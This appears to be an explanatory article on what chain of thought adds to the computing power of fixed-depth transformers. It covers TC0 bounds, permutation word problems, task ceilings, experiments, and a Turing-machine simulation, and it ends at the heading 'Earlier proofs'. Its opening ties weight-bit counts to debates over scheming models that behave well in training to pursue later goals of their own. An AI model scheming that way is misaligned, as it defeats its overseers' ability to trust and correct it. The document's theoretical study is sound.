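# What chain of thought lets a fixed-size transformer compute, and how few weight bits a serial algorithm needs

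## Transformers, written steps and the size of an algorithm

A transformer is the type of neural network inside nearly all current large language models. It takes in a text and produces the next token (a word, a piece of a word or a single character) in a fixed number of internal stages, however hard the problem in the text is. Before it answers, a model can also write intermediate tokens, called a chain of thought, and read them back as it goes. Theorems establish how much these tokens add to what the network can compute.

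A procedure that runs for a million steps can have a ten-line program. The theorems also bear on how much a network must store in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, to carry out such a procedure. This amount matters in arguments about whether training favours schemers, models that behave well in training as a means to a later goal of their own.

### The network and its generation loop

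Most current language models are decoder-only transformers, in which each position can use information from itself and earlier positions but not later ones. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) gives the standard formal description. The network first looks up a vector of d numbers for each token. It then adds a position encoding, a vector that depends only on the token's position. If each digit is a token, the 3 in 38 and the 3 in 83 therefore start out as different vectors.

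The vectors then pass through a stack of L layers, each consisting of an attention block followed by a feedforward block. Attention moves information between positions. It multiplies the vector at each position i by three weight matrices to get a query q_i, a key k_i and a value v_i. The score of position j for position i is the dot product of q_i and k_j divided by the square root of the key's length. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1 by taking the exponential of each score and dividing by the sum of all the exponentials. The output at position i is the average of the values under those weights. In effect, this looks up the contents of the positions whose keys match the query. A layer usually runs several of these lookups, called "heads", side by side. Many theorems replace softmax with hard attention, where the highest-scoring position gets all the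 weight. In the most common version, tied positions share the weight equally.

The feedforward block works on each position separately. It computes W₂ · ReLU(W₁x + b₁) + b₂, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Both blocks add their output to their input vector, so earlier information survives unless a later layer cancels it. Real networks also rescale the vectors, which is called layer normalisation. Theorists often leave it out for simplicity, although Kolaitis and Sengupta warn that how it is modelled can drastically change what the network can compute. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the vector at the last position into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The theorems usually take the top-scoring token as the output, whereas deployed models often pick at random among the likely ones.

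A transformer uses the same matrices at every position, so it needs no more of them for ten thousand tokens than for ten. The position encoding can be an exception. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) defines it as a trainable table with one column for every position up to some maximum, so it grows with the longest text the network has to handle. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (Brösamle and Eckstein, 2026) uses the binary digits of the position instead and does not count them as parameters. The difference matters because a trainable table can store an algorithm.

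One run of the network from the current text to the next token is a forward pass. To generate more, the model appends the new token to the text and runs again. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, write this loop as a recursion. Let f(x) be the token that the network outputs on text x, and let a dot stand for joining two pieces of text. Then

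f⁰(x) = x, and fᵏ⁺¹(x) = fᵏ(x) · f(fᵏ(x)).

Each intermediate round adds one written step, which the papers call a decoding step or CoT step. After t rounds on a prompt of n tokens, the text has n + t tokens.

The loop allows a longer chain of operations in which each depends on the one before. Within a pass, information only moves upward from layer to layer, and a result from the top can return to the bottom only as a written token. A pass through 100 layers can therefore do at most 100 layers of work in series. If the same model writes 10,000 tokens, the series can be a million layers long. Merrill and Sabharwal describe the written token as a kind of recurrent state, a memory that a computation updates and then consults at its next step, which the network lacks when it writes no intermediate tokens.

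Each number in this process has a finite number of bits, called the network's precision. Li and colleagues note that in practice it is 16 or 32, and Brösamle and Eckstein point out that rounding a network's intermediate values to 8 bits often does little harm. Some theorems likewise assume constant precision, the same for texts of every length. Others allow logarithmic precision, which grows as O(log n) for a text of n tokens, where O(·) means "at most a constant multiple of". This growth is slow, since 20 bits are enough to number a million positions and doubling the text takes only one more. The extra bits matter because a network that averages evenly over n positions has to represent the weight 1/n, which rounds to zero at constant precision once the text is long enough.

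### Circuits, size and depth

Complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources they require, used Boolean circuits to model computation in parallel stages long before transformers existed. A Boolean circuit is a network of gates without loops. Each gate applies a simple function, such as AND, OR or NOT, to input bits or the outputs of earlier gates. The size of a circuit is how many gates it has, and its depth is the largest number of gates that a signal passes through on its way to the output. If every gate fires as soon as its inputs are ready, depth measures time and size measures total work. A transformer with a fixed number of layers resembles a circuit of fixed depth, so Kolaitis and Sengupta treat circuits as the natural model to compare it with.

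A single circuit has a fixed number of inputs, so solving a problem for inputs of every length takes a family of circuits, one for each length n. Complexity classes limit how the circuits may grow as n increases. "Polynomial" in the table means at most some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³.

| Class | What solves its problems | Example problem |
|---|---|---|
| AC0 | Circuits of polynomial size and fixed depth, with NOT gates and with AND and OR gates that take any number of inputs | Adding two whole numbers in binary |
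| TC0 | The same, with majority gates as well, which output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1 | Deciding whether a string has more ones than zeros |
| NC1 | Circuits of polynomial size and depth O(log n), whose gates take at most two inputs | Following five cups through a list of n shuffles |
| P | Any algorithm that takes a polynomial number of steps | Working out the output of a given circuit on a given input |

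Addition is in the weakest class, AC0, even though a carry can travel the whole length of a number. A carry reaches a given column exactly when some column to its right produces one and every column in between passes it on. A few layers of gates with unlimited inputs can check all those possibilities at once. Researchers have known since the 1980s that AC0 circuits cannot compute majority.

A circuit of logarithmic depth can track the cups. Following the shuffles one by one takes n steps, but two consecutive shuffles are equivalent to a single shuffle, so a circuit can combine neighbouring pairs, then pairs of pairs, and reduce 1,024 shuffles to one in ten rounds. No one has found a way to do this in a fixed number of rounds with majority gates, and Li and colleagues report a widely held conjecture that it is impossible. Tracking the cups is also an example of running a finite automaton,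 a machine with a fixed set of internal states that reads its input once from left to right. This automaton has 120 states, one for each order of the cups.

The circuit problem in the last row has no known shortcut, not even one of the merging kind. It is complete for P, so a fixed-depth circuit family for it would yield one for every other problem in P.

Each class in the table contains the ones above it, but AC0 and TC0 are the only neighbouring classes that have been proved different. In August 2026, Kolaitis and Sengupta listed even whether TC0 equals P as an open question. Most researchers expect the classes to differ, and theorems about the limits of transformers often include a condition such as "unless TC0 = NC1".

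A non-uniform circuit family may have an unrelated circuit for each input length. It can even solve some problems that no algorithm solves, because the nth circuit can have the answer for length n built in. A uniform family comes from one finite program that constructs the nth circuit when given n. The problems with polynomial-size circuits, uniform or not, make up the class P/poly, which contains P.

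Brösamle and Eckstein call a transformer construction uniform if its depth, width and parameters stay fixed as inputs get longer. A single count of stored bits then holds for all input lengths. In a non-uniform construction, the network may have to grow with the length of the run it supports, and the added parts may store some of the algorithm.

### A long run from a small table

The standard model of an algorithm is the Turing machine. It has a tape of cells that each hold one symbol, a head over one of the cells, and a current state from a finite list. A rule table determines everything else: for each pair of state and symbol under the head, it gives the symbol to write, the direction in which to move and the next state. Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025), in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value*, study machines with five states and the two symbols 0 and 1. One of these machines,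 which Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock discovered in 1989, has this table:

| State | On reading 0 | On reading 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | write 1, move right, go to B | write 1, move left, go to C |
| B | write 1, move right, go to C | write 1, move right, go to B |
| C | write 1, move right, go to D | write 0, move left, go to E |
| D | write 1, move left, go to A | write 1, move left, go to D |
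| E | halt | write 0, move left, go to A |

The machine starts in state A on a tape of zeros. It writes three ones while moving right through states B and C into D, then writes a fourth and moves left in state A, where it reads a 1 and goes to C. It halts after 47,176,870 steps. Blanchard and colleagues proved that no machine of this size that halts from a blank tape runs longer, and a computer has checked the full proof.

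Each of the table's ten entries is either "halt" or one of 2 × 2 × 5 = 20 instructions, so there are 21¹⁰ possible tables, about 16.7 trillion. Specifying one takes only 44 bits, and the machine performs more than a million steps for each of those bits.

This run has no use outside the contest for long runs, but procedures with a purpose can be small too. Blanchard and colleagues mention a 25-state machine that tests even numbers in turn and halts if it finds one above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, which would disprove Goldbach's conjecture. The same arithmetic gives 101⁵⁰ possible tables of that size, so 333 bits identify the machine.

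### Weight bits and description length

The number of weight bits in a network is its number of parameters multiplied by the bits per parameter. Ten million parameters at 16 bits each make 160 million weight bits. The count has to include any position encoding tailored to the problem, because otherwise a construction could store its algorithm in the encoding without adding to the count.

Raw size of this kind can greatly overstate how much information an object contains. A string of a million ones occupies a million bits, but the 18-character Python program `print("1"*1000000)` produces it and occupies only 144 bits at eight bits per character. An object's description length, or Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest program that produces it. Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, apply this idea to functions, where the program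 must compute the function instead of printing a string.

A million coin flips take up the same million bits and almost certainly have no short program, because there are far fewer short programs than strings. Fewer than one string in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter than the string itself.

Description length depends on the programming language, but switching languages changes it by at most a constant, since a program can include a translator from one language to another. That constant matters when the numbers are small. The 44 bits of the five-state machine, for example, leave out the interpreter for its rule table, which a full description would have to include. No algorithm computes description length in general, because no general method decides which programs ever stop. Finding a short program therefore shows that an object is simple, but failing to find one is only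 weak evidence that it is complex.

A network's weights can take up far more bits than the shortest description of what it computes. For example, a table of binary codes for a million positions takes 20 million bits, but the instruction to write each position in binary generates the entire table. Shaw and colleagues draw on work on compressing trained networks, which has found that their real complexity can be far lower than their parameter count suggests. The number of weight bits, plus the fixed number of bits needed to describe the architecture, is therefore an upper limit on the description length of what a network computes, and sometimes a very loose one.

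The rule table for a procedure of a million steps may therefore take almost no weight bits. A transformer that carries out the procedure by writing out its steps also needs weights to keep track of positions and to find the right symbol in what it has written so far. It is less obvious how many bits those weights take, or whether that number grows with the number of steps.

Expressivity is what some setting of the weights can compute, whether or not training finds that setting. Learnability is what a training procedure finds from a feasible amount of data and computation. Expressivity does not guarantee learnability. For example, Shaw and colleagues constructed a compact solution to an algorithmic task by hand, but standard optimizers starting from random weights failed to find solutions of such low complexity.

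## What one forward pass cannot compute

A forward pass has a fixed number of layers, so for some problems, no setting of the weights can give correct answers in a single pass once the inputs are long enough. Theorists prove these limits by translating the pass into a fixed-depth circuit and finding problems that such circuits cannot solve.

### From a pass to a circuit

Merrill and Sabharwal proved the standard limit in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023). If a transformer has a fixed number of layers and logarithmic precision, a family of TC0 circuits can compute anything it computes in one pass. Proofs of this kind build a small circuit for each operation in a layer and then join the circuits, as Kolaitis and Sengupta outline.

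Most of the operations involve only a few short numbers at a time. A number with O(log n) bits has only polynomially many possible values, so a polynomial-size circuit can contain a complete table for a function such as the exponential in softmax. Averages are harder because attention may add n numbers at each position, and a fixed-depth circuit cannot add them one by one. But majority gates can count the ones in a column of binary digits in a fixed number of stages, which is enough to add n numbers.

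Every position has its own copy of these circuits, which adds width but not depth. Stacking L layers multiplies the depth by L, and L stays the same as n grows, so the full circuit has polynomial size and fixed depth. The argument holds for any weights, and even for vectors whose length grows as a power of n. Adding weights within these limits therefore doesn't let a network that answers in one pass compute anything outside TC0.

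Li and colleagues proved a tighter limit for constant precision, where a single pass fits into AC0, the class without majority gates. Their proof treats the addition of n rounded numbers as a finite automaton whose state is the total so far. Rounded addition preserves order, so if one total is at least as large as another, it remains so after the same number is added to both and the results are rounded. Repeatedly adding the same sequence of numbers therefore moves the total in one direction until it stops, so the total cannot cycle. An automaton without such cycles cannot count, even to tell odd from even, and by a classical theorem of Robert McNaughton and Seymour Papert it has AC0 circuits.

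Number formats used in practice behave this way too. Li and colleagues point out that BF16, the 16-bit format used by the language model Llama 2, has no number between 256 and 258. A count that goes up by 1 in this format gets stuck at 256.

Li and colleagues also found a gap in the earlier TC0 proofs, which assume that a sum stays exact until a single rounding at the end. Hardware rounds along the way, so the order of the additions can change the result. They closed the gap for fixed-point numbers, which have a set number of digits after the point, but left it open for floating-point numbers with logarithmic precision.

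### Multiplying permutations

TC0 includes multiplication, division and sorting. The usual candidate for a problem outside it is the word problem of a group. A group is a collection of operations that one can combine and undo, such as the shuffles of five cups. The input is a list of n operations g₁, g₂, …, gₙ, and the task is to find their product, the single operation with the same effect as the whole list. The 120 shuffles of five cups form the group S5, and the 60 that take an even number of swaps form a smaller group, A5.

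The difficulty depends on the group. The group Z60 also has 60 operations, each adding a number modulo 60. The order in which they are applied makes no difference, so a circuit can count how often each one occurs and calculate the product from the counts. TC0 circuits also exist for "solvable" groups, which break down into commutative pieces like Z60. Neither S5 nor A5 breaks down this way.

David Barrington proved in 1986 that the word problem of S5 is complete for NC1. An AC0 circuit can turn any NC1 problem into a list of shuffles whose product contains the answer. In this translation the identity, which leaves every cup in place, stands for "false", and a shuffle that moves all five cups around a cycle stands for "true". Take a shuffle a for one statement and b for another, and form the product

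a · b · a⁻¹ · b⁻¹.

If either statement is false, its shuffle and that shuffle's inverse are both the identity, so the other two shuffles cancel and the product is the identity. If both are true, and the two cycles are chosen suitably, the product is another cycle of all five cups. The four shuffles therefore compute an AND. Each further level of a formula makes the list four times longer, so a formula of depth O(log n) becomes a list of polynomial length. The method fails in a commutative group because this product is always the identity there.

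A TC0 circuit family for this problem would therefore put all of NC1 in TC0. A fixed-depth transformer with logarithmic precision that solved it in one pass at every length would imply that the two classes are equal. The problem is easy with chain of thought, because the model can write down the running product after each shuffle and compute the next one with one multiplication.

The same limit applies to tasks that look less like algebra. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) studies prompts that list the links of two separate chains in any order and then name a starting point. The model has to find the end of that point's chain. The paper converts lists of shuffles into this task to prove that, if TC0 and NC1 differ, no fixed-depth transformer can solve it in one step for all chain lengths. The same holds for any constant number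 of written steps.

### Which limits are proved

The limit at constant precision is proven without relying on any conjecture. AC0 circuits cannot compute parity, which is whether a string has an odd number of ones. Johan Håstad proved that on long random strings they do barely better than chance. A single pass at constant precision has the same limitation, but a pass with logarithmic precision can compute parity by counting the ones.

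The results on S5 and A5 at logarithmic precision all depend on the conjecture that TC0 differs from NC1. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, September 2026) lists that question as open, and proved lower bounds are far from settling it. *Almost-Everywhere Near-Cubic Wire Lower Bounds for SYM ◦ THR and THR ◦ THR* (Nag, August 2026) shows that a certain problem needs nearly n³ wires in circuits with two layers of threshold gates, a general form of majority gate, whereas TC0 allows any fixed number of layers and any power of n.

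Widely trusted conjectures of this kind can be false. Aaronson (2026), in *Podcast about the Topic*, reports that an OpenAI model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in late October. Many results in complexity theory had assumed this hypothesis, which says that 3SAT, a standard problem about satisfying logical formulas, takes exponential time.

One limit on deeper transformers needs no conjecture at all. Chen, Peng and Wu proved in 2024 that a decoder-only transformer with L layers cannot apply L functions from its prompt one after another if

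H · d · p ≤ n^(2^(−4L)),

where H is the number of attention heads in a layer, d the length of each head's vectors and p the precision in bits. Kurtulush (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, calculated when this inequality starts to hold for real models. For Qwen-2.5-7B, an open model with 28 layers, the prompt would need more than 10^(10^34) tokens. The theorem establishes that a single pass has a serial limit, but it rules out nothing at practical lengths.

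### Filler tokens and extra layers

Filler tokens, such as a row of dots, do not get a model past the TC0 bound. A dot's content does not depend on anything the model has computed, so it cannot carry a result back to the first layer as an ordinary written step does. All the dots could have been in the prompt from the start, and a single pass would process them at once. They add positions for parallel work but no sequential steps, so the circuit stays in TC0 as long as the number of dots is polynomial in n.

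Filler can still help with problems that split into parallel parts, and He and colleagues cite experiments in which filler reproduced some of the gains from a chain of thought. Li and colleagues cite an earlier test in which models prompted to write only dots before answering did no better than when they answered directly.

Extra layers do add stages, and a transformer can use them to merge neighbouring shuffles in pairs, as a circuit of logarithmic depth does. A million shuffles then take about 20 rounds of a few layers each. A transformer whose depth grows with log n can therefore solve the word problem of any finite group without writing any intermediate tokens. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) studies transformers of this kind. The extra layers don't need new weights, because a network can run the same layers repeatedly.

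A fixed model has limited depth, but the pairing method lets a moderate number of layers do a lot of serial work. Each additional round doubles the length of the list the network can handle.

### The ceiling of a task

The circuit bounds described so far concern perfect answers. A network that fails on one input in a billion does not solve the problem in this sense, although nobody would notice in practice. He and colleagues therefore measure how often a fixed-depth circuit can be right. For circuits C of depth at most d and size at most nˢ, they define the ceiling of a task as the best achievable accuracy on random inputs x of length n:

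ceilingₙ(d, s) = max Pr[C(x) = y(x)],

where y(x) is the correct answer. The definition fixes d and s before n grows. Otherwise the ceiling would always be 1, because at any single length a large enough circuit can store every answer in a table.

They call a task inherently serial if no TC0 circuit family answers every input correctly. It is average-case serial if the ceiling stays below 1 by a constant margin on long inputs, and maximally serial if the ceiling falls to the accuracy of guessing. Group word problems provide an example of each. The three serial examples in the table depend on a version of the conjecture that TC0 and NC1 differ.

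| Input | Ceiling on long lists | Type of task |
|---|---|---|
| Random lists from Z60 | 1 | Not serial |
| Lists from A5 that nearly always contain at most three shuffles other than the identity | Approaches 1 | Inherently serial |
| Random lists from S5 | 1/60, twice the accuracy of guessing | Average-case serial |
| Random lists from A5 | 1/60, the same as guessing | Maximally serial |

The lists in the second row are easy because a circuit can pick out the few shuffles that matter and multiply only those. For S5, a circuit can count the shuffles that take an odd number of swaps. The product is odd if that count is odd and even otherwise, which leaves 60 of the 120 possible products.

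In A5 every shuffle is even, so this shortcut has nothing to work with. The proof that no other shortcut exists uses a disguise. Choose random elements h₀, h₁, …, hₙ of A5 and replace each gᵢ with

hᵢ₋₁⁻¹ · gᵢ · hᵢ.

The disguised list is completely random, but neighbouring h's cancel when it is multiplied out, leaving h₀⁻¹ · (g₁g₂⋯gₙ) · hₙ. Anyone who has h₀ and hₙ can recover the original product. If a TC0 circuit did even slightly better than guessing on random lists, one could run it on many disguises of any given list at once, combine the results, and solve the word problem on every input in TC0.

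He et al. use these definitions to derive three theorems about transformers that write a chain of thought. The theorems hold for any weights.

The necessity theorem covers replacing a finished chain with text that does not depend on it, such as filler, random tokens or a copy of the question. The final answer then comes from the replacement and one last pass, both of which fit into TC0. Accuracy therefore cannot exceed the ceiling, however long the discarded chain was.

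According to the depth theorem, a TC0 circuit cannot write the model's chain, even approximately. Replacing the model's chains with the circuit's would change its accuracy by at most the distance between the two distributions of chains, which is the largest difference in the probability they give to any set of chains. Accuracy would then be at or below the ceiling, so the distance must be at least the model's accuracy minus the ceiling. For a model that always multiplies long random lists of elements of A5 correctly, this lower bound is close to 59/60, and a distance of 1 would mean that the model and the circuit never produce the same chain. Training cannot compress such a chain into a constant number of tokens without losing accuracy.

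The locality theorem concerns the end of the chain, where the model computes its answer from the prompt and the finished chain in one pass. Some TC0 circuit can compute the same answer from the same input, so any work that exceeds TC0 must happen while the model generates the chain.

All three theorems hold even if people can't understand the chain or it doesn't accurately describe the model's reasoning. They also apply to models that feed vectors back into the network instead of tokens.

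### Tests with small models

Li and colleagues trained small transformers of various depths on four problems. Each model used vectors of 512 numbers and eight attention heads, and trained for a million steps. The models answered directly in one setting and wrote intermediate results first in another. In a third setting, the control, they received the intermediate results as training targets at earlier positions but could not write them down and read them back. Comparing the control with the other two settings separates the benefit of extra information during training from the benefit of extra serial steps.

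On permutation composition, where the model had to name the final position of each of five objects, only models with a chain did well. Without a chain, accuracy was mostly about 20%, the same as guessing among the five positions at random. The second problem was iterated squaring, which means squaring a number r n times and keeping the remainder after division by p each time. Models with a single layer could do this with a chain, but models without a chain had difficulty learning it. The third was the circuit value problem, which asks for the output of a given circuit. Models with a chain again did better than those in both other settings, and on all three problems the advantage was especially large for shallow models.

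The fourth problem was addition modulo a small number, which TC0 circuits can do. Shallow models in the control setting handled it well at moderate lengths, as the theory predicts, although chains of thought still helped on long inputs. Iterated squaring is weaker evidence for the theory than the other two serial problems. Cryptographers believe it has no parallel shortcut when the modulus p is the product of two large primes, but Li and colleagues used single primes below 1,000.

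He and colleagues trained models with two, four or eight layers on group word problems. Four-layer models that wrote out the running products multiplied lists of up to 128 elements of A5 with perfect accuracy. When the researchers replaced the finished chains with filler, random tokens or a fixed template, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, about what guessing would give (1.7%). Models trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final answer also depended on their chains. On lists of 32 elements, they scored 71% to 80% with their chains and 1.4% to 1.9% without them.

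The drop to chance is consistent with the necessity theorem but does not show that the task needed a chain. Accuracy also fell to chance on Z60, where the ceiling is 1. A model that has learned to rely on its chain can fail without it even on problems a single pass could solve.

Models trained without a chain of thought are a better test of a single pass, and He and colleagues trained such models to output the correct running product at every position, much as Li and colleagues did in their control setting. On A5, two-layer models failed once lists reached 16 elements and four-layer models failed once they reached 64, while eight-layer models still scored 89% at 64 elements. In a long list, two-layer models could keep track of the product for about 8 elements, four-layer models for about 30 and eight-layer models for about 110.

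These models did far more than one multiplication per layer. Over the three depths, the length of list they could handle grew roughly with the square of the number of layers. The longest lists in this comparison had 128 elements, which may have limited the eight-layer result.

Some of the other failures come from training, not from the bound. The group A4 × Z5 is solvable, so its ceiling is 1, but four-layer models without a chain got only a quarter of the products right on lists of 128 elements. They had learned to compute the part of the answer that depends on counts and then guessed among the four remaining candidates. In another experiment, He and colleagues trained four-layer models to write only every second running product, or fewer. Accuracy on A5 stayed at chance, even though a chain with every second product still grows with the list and each pass only has to multiply in two more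 elements. Models of the same depth had tracked about 30 products in one pass when trained with each product as a target.

### Language models without written reasoning

He and colleagues also tested four open reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics problems. They let each model finish its reasoning, then replaced the reasoning with other text and made the model answer immediately. When the replacement was filler, accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, fell by 52 to 60 percentage points, to between 13% and 33%. On AIME, an American high-school contest, the largest model, Qwen3-32B, lost 82 points on the 2024 problems and 69 points on the 2025 problems.

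Shuffling the sentences of the reasoning changed accuracy by at most 4.5 points. Cutting the reasoning short had a much larger effect. When Qwen3-32B had only the first half of its reasoning on the 2024 AIME problems, it answered 33% correctly, and the correct answer already appeared in that half in 38% of cases. With three quarters of the reasoning, the figures were 60% and 68%. The last pass seems mostly to have copied an answer the model had already written, which fits the locality theorem.

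The size of these losses does not show how many of the problems require serial computation, because nobody has established the ceiling of either benchmark. Accuracy also fell in a control experiment where Qwen3-32B had to count marked items in a text, which a single pass can do in principle. On the longest texts, the model was right 97% of the time with its reasoning and 17% of the time when filler replaced the reasoning. He and colleagues had expected almost no loss on this task.

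Kurtulush instead compared direct and step-by-step answers from three open 2024 models to the same questions. Direct answers could contain at most 32 tokens, or 64 on MATH. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, first without written reasoning and then with it.

| Model | GSM8K (school arithmetic) | MATH (competition problems) | MMLU (general knowledge) | ARC-Challenge (school science) |
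|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.8 → 73.6 | 4.7 → 63.3 | 68.8 → 71.3 | 82.2 → 85.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 23.1 → 91.1 | 16.8 → 84.3 | 74.1 → 78.7 | 90.5 → 90.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 39.9 → 93.8 | 31.9 → 87.3 | 82.0 → 84.4 | 94.5 → 95.2 |

Written reasoning made a large difference in mathematics but almost none on the two multiple-choice tests. Direct answers became less accurate as problems required more steps, while step-by-step answers stayed accurate. Kurtulush acknowledges that the high ARC scores may partly reflect questions the models had seen in training.

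GSM8K problems take only two to eight steps, and the smallest of these models has 28 layers. The TC0 bound applies to inputs that grow without limit, so it cannot explain failures on problems this short. Four layers were enough to track about 30 products in A5 when a model was trained only for that task. The low scores for direct answers therefore reflect what these models learned to do in a single pass, and better training or larger models could raise them without contradicting any theorem. Qwen-2.5-32B answered 40% of the GSM8K problems directly, compared with 23% for the 7-billion-parameter version.

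For inputs of a fixed length, weights can in principle replace serial steps. A network could store the product of every possible list of 20 elements of A5, but the table would need 60²⁰ entries, or about 4 × 10³⁵. A model that writes the running products one at a time needs a multiplication table with 3,600 entries.

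## How written steps simulate a Turing machine

A transformer that writes intermediate tokens can record one step of an algorithm in each token and continue from there in the next pass. In their paper on chain of thought, Merrill and Sabharwal proved that for every Turing machine there is a transformer with fixed weights that simulates t steps of the machine by writing t intermediate tokens, provided that t grows no faster than some power of the input length.

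The main difficulty is memory, because a Turing machine can overwrite its tape, whereas a transformer can only add to its text. In every pass, the transformer has to work out from this text where the machine's head is and which symbol is under it.

### Running a finite automaton

Merrill and Sabharwal begin with finite automata, which have no tape. An automaton's rule table δ gives the next state for each pair of current state and input symbol. The transformer has a token for every state. It reads the input symbols σ₁, …, σₙ, writes the start state q₀, and then writes the later states one at a time:

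qₖ = δ(qₖ₋₁, σₖ).

After qₙ, it writes its answer, which is "accept" if qₙ is an accepting state. For the five cups, the written states are the running products.

Each pass needs the previous state qₖ₋₁ and the next input symbol σₖ. The state is the latest token, so it is already at the position where the network computes its output, but attention has to fetch the symbol from the input. The feedforward block can then apply the rule table, for instance with one hidden unit for each pair of state and symbol. If s is 1 when the state matches, a is 1 when the symbol matches, and each is 0 otherwise, then ReLU(s + a − 1) is 1 only when both match. The unit's output weights then produce the vector for the next state.

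To fetch the right symbol, the network has to number the input symbols and the written states, which it does by averaging. The text begins with a start marker. One attention head spreads its weight evenly over all earlier tokens, with the value 1 at the marker and 0 everywhere else. The kth input symbol has k tokens to its left, including the marker, so the head returns 1/k there. Another head averages over only the marker and the earlier written tokens. At the token qₖ₋₁, it averages over k tokens, so it also returns 1/k.

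The two positions now hold the same number, but a plain dot product cannot match them. For a query of 1/3, the product with a key of 1/j is largest at j = 1, not at the matching position, j = 3.

### Exact lookup by position

Merrill and Sabharwal solve this with layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean from a vector's entries and divides the result by its length. Their "layer-norm hash" turns two numbers x and y into a vector of length 1:

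φ(x, y) = layer_norm(x, y, −x, −y) = (x, y, −x, −y) / √(2x² + 2y²).

The four entries add up to zero, so subtracting the mean changes nothing. Multiplying x and y by the same positive number changes nothing either, because the division cancels it. In particular,

φ(x/i, 1/i) = φ(x, 1).

This property is useful because attention produces averages. A count of x over i tokens comes out as x/i, where i varies by position. If the network also has 1/i, the hash removes the denominator and leaves a vector that depends only on x.

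Write φₓ for φ(x, 1). The dot product of two such vectors is

φ_q · φ_k = (qk + 1) / √((q² + 1)(k² + 1)).

Both vectors have length 1, so their dot product cannot exceed 1. It equals 1 only if (q² + 1)(k² + 1) = (qk + 1)². The two sides differ by (q − k)², so the score is highest exactly when q = k. For a query of 3, a key of 3 scores 1, a key of 4 scores 0.997 and a key of 2 scores 0.990. Hard attention selects the key with the highest score, however small its lead.

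To run the automaton, the network hashes the value 1/k at each position. Attention from the token qₖ₋₁ then goes entirely to σₖ.

### Recording changes to a tape

To simulate a Turing machine, the transformer records only what changes at each step, because copying the whole tape every time would be wasteful. Each token contains the new state, the symbol the machine writes and the direction the head moves. There are finitely many combinations, so a finite vocabulary covers them. Merrill and Sabharwal allow machines with a read-only input tape, several work tapes and an output tape, and each token records the changes on all of them.

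The tape head's position is the sum of its moves, with +1 for a step right and −1 for a step left. The network uses attention to find this position, but attention averages the moves instead of adding them, so it returns the position divided by the number of tokens. The hash then removes that denominator.

Next, the network reads the input tape. The key of each input symbol is the hash of its position, and the query is the hash of the head position. An extra coordinate lowers the score of every written token by 1, which keeps those tokens out of the lookup. Attention returns the symbol it finds and the hash of that symbol's position. If this hash differs from the one in the query, the head is outside the input and the network treats the cell as blank.

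When the network reads a work tape, the head may have visited the same cell many times. All those visits match the query equally well, so hard attention would average their symbols instead of returning the latest one. The network therefore adds a small bonus to the scores of later tokens. For cell numbers up to i, a wrong cell's score can come within about 1/(2i⁴) of a perfect match, so the bonus must be smaller than that to keep a wrong cell from outscoring the right one.

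Merrill and Sabharwal obtain such a term from the fractions 1/i, which attention can compute. The difference between neighbouring fractions is 1/(i − 1) − 1/i = 1/(i(i − 1)). Taking differences three times gives

6 / (i(i − 1)(i − 2)(i − 3)),

which shrinks about as fast as 1/i⁴. The network divides this by 100 and uses it as a penalty, with separate values for the first few positions. The penalty gets smaller along the text, so later tokens score slightly higher.

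The feedforward block uses the current state and the symbols under all the heads to find the rule and produce the next token. Once the machine halts, the transformer copies out the output tape, one symbol per token. Old symbols remain in the text, but after a later write to the same cell, a lookup of that cell no longer returns the old symbol.

### A run of seven steps

Lecture slides by Chiang, Rawski and colleagues (2024), *Transformers and Turing Machines*, use a machine that accepts a row of ones if its length is a power of two. The machine sweeps along the row again and again, removing half of the remaining ones each time, and accepts when only one is left. It has a single tape, which holds the input at the start, and it replaces the first 1 with a blank to mark the left end. These are its rules:

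| State | On reading 1 | On reading x | On reading a blank |
|---|---|---|---|
| q1 | write a blank, move right, go to q2 | reject | reject |
| q2 | write x, move right, go to q3 | move right | accept |
| q3 | move right, go to q4 | move right | move left, go to q5 |
| q4 | write x, move right, go to q3 | move right | reject |
| q5 | move left | move left | move right, go to q2 |

On the input 11, the ones occupy cells 0 and 1 and every other cell is blank. The transformer first writes a token that puts the machine in state q1 without moving the head. It then writes one token per step. If a rule leaves a symbol unchanged, the token still records it.

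| Step | Cell under the head | What attention retrieves | Token written |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1, from the input | (q2, blank, right) |
| 2 | 1 | 1, from the input | (q3, x, right) |
| 3 | 2 | nothing, so the cell is blank | (q5, blank, left) |
| 4 | 1 | x, from step 2 | (q5, x, left) |
| 5 | 0 | blank, from step 1 | (q2, blank, right) |
| 6 | 1 | x, from step 4 | (q2, x, right) |
| 7 | 2 | blank, from step 3 | accept |

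Step 6 uses every part of the lookup. The moves so far are right, right, left, left and right, which add up to 1. Averaging over these five tokens and the opening token gives 1/6 for the head position, and the token count is also represented as 1/6. At step 2, the average covered only two tokens, and both numbers were 1/2. The hash is φ₁ = (½, ½, −½, −½) at both steps.

The network compares this hash with the hashes of the cells that earlier tokens wrote to. The tokens from steps 1 and 5 wrote to cell 0 and score 0.707. The token from step 3 wrote to cell 2 and scores 0.949. The tokens from steps 2 and 4 both wrote to cell 1 and score 1, and the bonus for later tokens breaks the tie in favour of step 4.

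### Earlier proofs

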